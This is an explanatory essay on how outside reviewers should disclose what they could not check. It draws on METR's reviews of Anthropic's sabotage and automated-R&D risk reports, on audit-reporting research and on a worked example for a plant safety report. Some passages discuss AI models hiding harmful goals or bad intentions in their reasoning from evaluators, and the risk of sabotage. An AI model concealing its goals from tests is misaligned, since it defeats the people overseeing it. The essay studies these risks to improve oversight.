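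METR, which tested AI-written code with project maintainers, has also reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its AI models pose little risk of catastrophe. METR states in these reviews what it could not check.

In 2025 Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed, but disclosed several limits:

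- METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into training the newer models.
- Anthropic answered a checklist of METR's assumptions, but METR could not publish the answers.
- METR wanted to test those answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, and had managed to interview only one.

One of the answers shows why such limits matter. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on how the model wrote out its reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

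METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. Nobody could have ruled out unmarked redactions from the public version alone.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR assessed all five redactions and found them reasonable on balance, but it did not assess whether Anthropic should have published other information it had shared with METR privately. For example, Anthropic told METR in private correspondence that an automated scan for training tasks that might encourage a model to seek power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic had people do a basic check of the unscanned tasks.

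In the same review, METR also rated its agreement with each of Anthropic's main claims, which let it record when it was undecided. It marked itself "uncertain" about whether Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

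METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate scientific research. METR did not review two other sections of the report, on chemical and biological weapons. Because it lacked the expertise, it also did not look deeply into a premise of the argument, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

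METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in that review too, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any risky field. Saying only that METR agreed would therefore credit the report with evidence that came from elsewhere.

Anthropic could veto publication of both 2026 reviews. Readers of published reviews normally can't tell whether a company has suppressed others. Anthropic partly addressed this by letting METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people could have noticed if one never appeared. METR wants future agreements to give companies control only over redactions.

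### When the reviewer has seen more than it can publish

METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four AI companies, that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where noted. In November 2026, after studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR could not give the same assurance this time, acknowledging in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk.

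METR responded with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to uncutnews.ch's German translation, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR also warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

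That is a serious reason for withholding evidence, but it leaves the reader in the same position. METR had examined the evidence, while everyone else had to rely on METR's account of what it showed. A disclosure should therefore say who, if anyone, has seen each piece of evidence.

Some reports get no outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

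### How much of a review to publish

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, set out the choices for an AI company that hires an outsider to check whether it follows its own safety policy. The company could publish nothing, acknowledge that a review took place, or release a summary or a detailed report. It could also give different readers different amounts of information. Homewood and colleagues suggest three levels of ambition:

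| Approach | What the public gets | What selected outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | Confirmation that a review took place | Nothing further |
| More ambitious | The overall result | A summary report |
| Comprehensive | A summary report | Detailed results |

Companies have reasons to withhold some details. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. But under the minimalist approach, people know only that a review happened and could easily believe that the company passed. Even the overall result is hard to interpret without knowing what the reviewer saw. A company could usually publish a list of the topics and types of evidence the reviewer examined without revealing the evidence itself.

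These reviews are also designed to check only whether a company follows its safety policy, not whether the policy is good enough. A company could pass by following a weak policy, so the published result should make that limit clear.

### One inaccessible part or a percentage

A reviewer who wants to summarise coverage in a single rating can let the worst part decide it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a scheme that does this. An outside assessor divides an AI system's development into five stages, from its original purpose to monitoring after release. The stages contain 41 topics in total. For each topic, the assessor rates both how the team worked and what resulted, then gives every stage one of four ratings:

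1. The assessor had inadequate access.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline standards.
3. The system meets baseline standards, without evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

If the assessor cannot rate a topic because of inadequate access, the stage that topic belongs to gets a 1, and so does the whole system. A company therefore cannot make up for withholding its test results by being open about everything else.

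The rule can also hide what the assessor learned. If the assessor finds a serious failure in the data stage but cannot get access to the testing stage, the overall rating is 1, for inadequate access. An auditor who disclaimed an opinion would have to describe that failure. The report template of Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues reduces the problem by listing each stage's rating alongside the overall one.

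The scheme is also hard to satisfy. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues tried it on two real systems but did not collect the data, performance records or documentation needed to rate the outcomes. Under their rule, both systems would probably have received the lowest rating. They acknowledge that outsiders often struggle to get such material, and they present the trials as early tests.

The usual alternative is to report the percentage of the document reviewed. Suppose specialists read 28 of the safety report's 40 chapters in full, sample seven and leave five unread. The official could report 70% coverage, or 88% if sampled chapters count. Under the worst-part rule, the review would get the lowest rating, the same as if the specialists had read 39 chapters or none.

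A percentage gives credit for progress, but it also rewards reviewers for reading the easy chapters first. It doesn't show whether the five unread chapters describe the shutdown system or the staff car park. Percentages can mix up the four states as well. Saha and Shukla (2026), in *An Automated Framework for Cybersecurity Policy Compliance Assessment Against Security Control Standards*, score an organisation's written security policies against 1,007 requirements, counting each partly covered requirement as half. In one organisation, experts judged that the policies fully covered 110 requirements, partly covered 421 and did not cover 476. That gives

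(110 + 0.5 × 421)/1,007 ≈ 32%.

An organisation that fully covered 32% of the requirements and ignored the rest would get the same score, although it would need very different improvements.

In the safety report, the worst-part rule makes sense for the chapters that the safety conclusion depends on, because nobody can vouch for that conclusion if one of them hasn't been examined. For the other chapters, the official can list how many are in each state.

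### How the gaps disappear

Even an accurate record is of little use if reviewers or readers mistake partial coverage for full coverage. Saha and Shukla's study shows how easily reviewers can make this mistake. They had AI models read two organisations' policies, 356 and 395 pages long, and label each requirement as fully, partly or not covered. For example, a policy that tells staff to review access rights without saying who should do it or how often provides only partial coverage, but a model may label it full because it finds a passage on the right subject.

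The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched the experts' labels 91% of the time for one organisation and 85% for the other. Its mistakes were mostly confusions of neighbouring categories, such as full and partial coverage. Saha and Shukla had the model work in separate steps, including listing what the policy left out. When the model did everything in one step with the same passages, it matched the experts only 70% and 69% of the time, and it tended to label partial coverage as full if a policy merely mentioned the subject.

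Saha and Shukla call this *false assurance*, because a reader who sees "fully covered" has no reason to look further. The opposite mistake only creates unnecessary work. The two experts also disagreed most often about whether coverage was partial or full, so some of the errors reflect a judgement that is hard to make. The models are old, and newer ones may do better.

Information can also disappear when someone summarises a result. To judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The answers changed as follows:

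1. Eleven employees answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely and two that it was already possible.
2. Anthropic followed up with the five who had not answered "unlikely". Four then gave an answer below 50%, while the fifth never directly answered the question.
3. Anthropic's risk report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

In the published summary of its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct this. The lowest likelihood employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Readers could not see the missing answer or this range in the statement that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

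Research on audit reports is mixed on how well readers understand such qualifications. In a 1979 experiment, Robert Libby found no large differences between auditors and bankers in how they understood various audit reports, including qualified ones. In focus groups held by Gray, Turner, Coram and Mock (2011), many people who used company accounts wanted to know whether the auditor's opinion was clean but did not read the whole report. Bankers have training and money at stake, so Libby's result may not apply to how the public would read a safety review.

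### Do long lists of exclusions help anyone?

A sentence such as "this review may not have identified every error" is true of every review, so readers learn nothing from it about the one they are reading. Sceptics object that reviewers list exclusions to protect themselves from blame and that nobody else benefits, which is a fair criticism of sentences like this.

By contrast, METR disclosed that it had not reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons. A reader worried about biological weapons now knows to look elsewhere, perhaps to another reviewer who read those sections. An exclusion is useful when it names something the review could have covered but did not.

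A long list of gaps is still a problem. Sirois, Bédard and Bera (2018) tracked people's eye movements as they read company accounts in which the auditor had highlighted certain matters. Readers found those matters sooner and spent more time on them, but when there were several, they paid less attention to the rest of the accounts. An official should therefore put the few gaps that could change the conclusion on the first page and the full list in an appendix. METR does something similar when it says whether a redaction was important to its conclusions. cargo-vet's list of exemptions can run to hundreds of entries because a program checks it.

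Protecting reviewers can also improve a review, because a specialist who can write "not examined" without embarrassment has less reason to approve a chapter they only skimmed.

### A statement for the safety report

Suppose the specialists read 28 chapters of the safety report in full, sampled seven and left five unread. They also compared 60 of the 780 pairs of chapters. The official could publish the following statement, with the remaining details invented for the example:

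> The review has not established that the plant is safe to operate, because the safety conclusion depends on two chapters that the specialists could not settle and one that nobody has read. Specialists read 28 chapters in full, one specialist to a chapter, and 26 of these have no known uncorrected faults. The other two are undecided because half of the test records behind the failure rate in chapter 12 are missing and the operator has not produced the latest starter battery test for chapter 31. In seven more chapters, specialists checked 10 of each chapter's 50 claims, chosen at random, and all 70 were correct. If the specialists recognise every false claim they check, there is 95% confidence that at most 13 of the 350 claims in these chapters are false. Nobody has read chapters 17, 33, 35, 36 and 39. Chapter 17 sets the valve size on which the pressure limit in chapter 9 depends, so the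 approval of chapter 9 is provisional. According to the authors, the safety conclusion does not use the other four. Specialists also compared 60 pairs of chapters that depend on each other and found one contradiction, about how quickly cooling water arrives, which the authors have corrected. Nobody compared the other 720 pairs, looked for conflicts involving three or more chapters, or measured how many faults these specialists miss. To complete the review, the operator needs to supply the missing records, and a valve specialist needs to read chapter 17.

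The official could also have written that specialists had reviewed 35 of the 40 chapters and found no uncorrected faults. That would be accurate, but it would count sampled chapters as reviewed and treat the two undecided chapters as if they had passed. It would also leave out the unread chapter that the pressure limit depends on.

The limit of 13 false claims depends heavily on what share of false claims the specialists noticed. If they noticed only 30%, the limit would rise to about 49. The comparisons support no such limit for the other 720 pairs, because the specialists chose the 60 pairs for their connections, not at random. At least 185 of the 780 pairs include an unread chapter, so specialists cannot compare them properly until someone reads that chapter.

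The statement applies only to the version of the report that the specialists saw. If the operator changes the valve size after someone has read chapter 17, both that chapter and the approval of chapter 9 need to be checked again. Anyone who shortens the statement should keep its first two sentences, which contain the verdict and the reasons for it.
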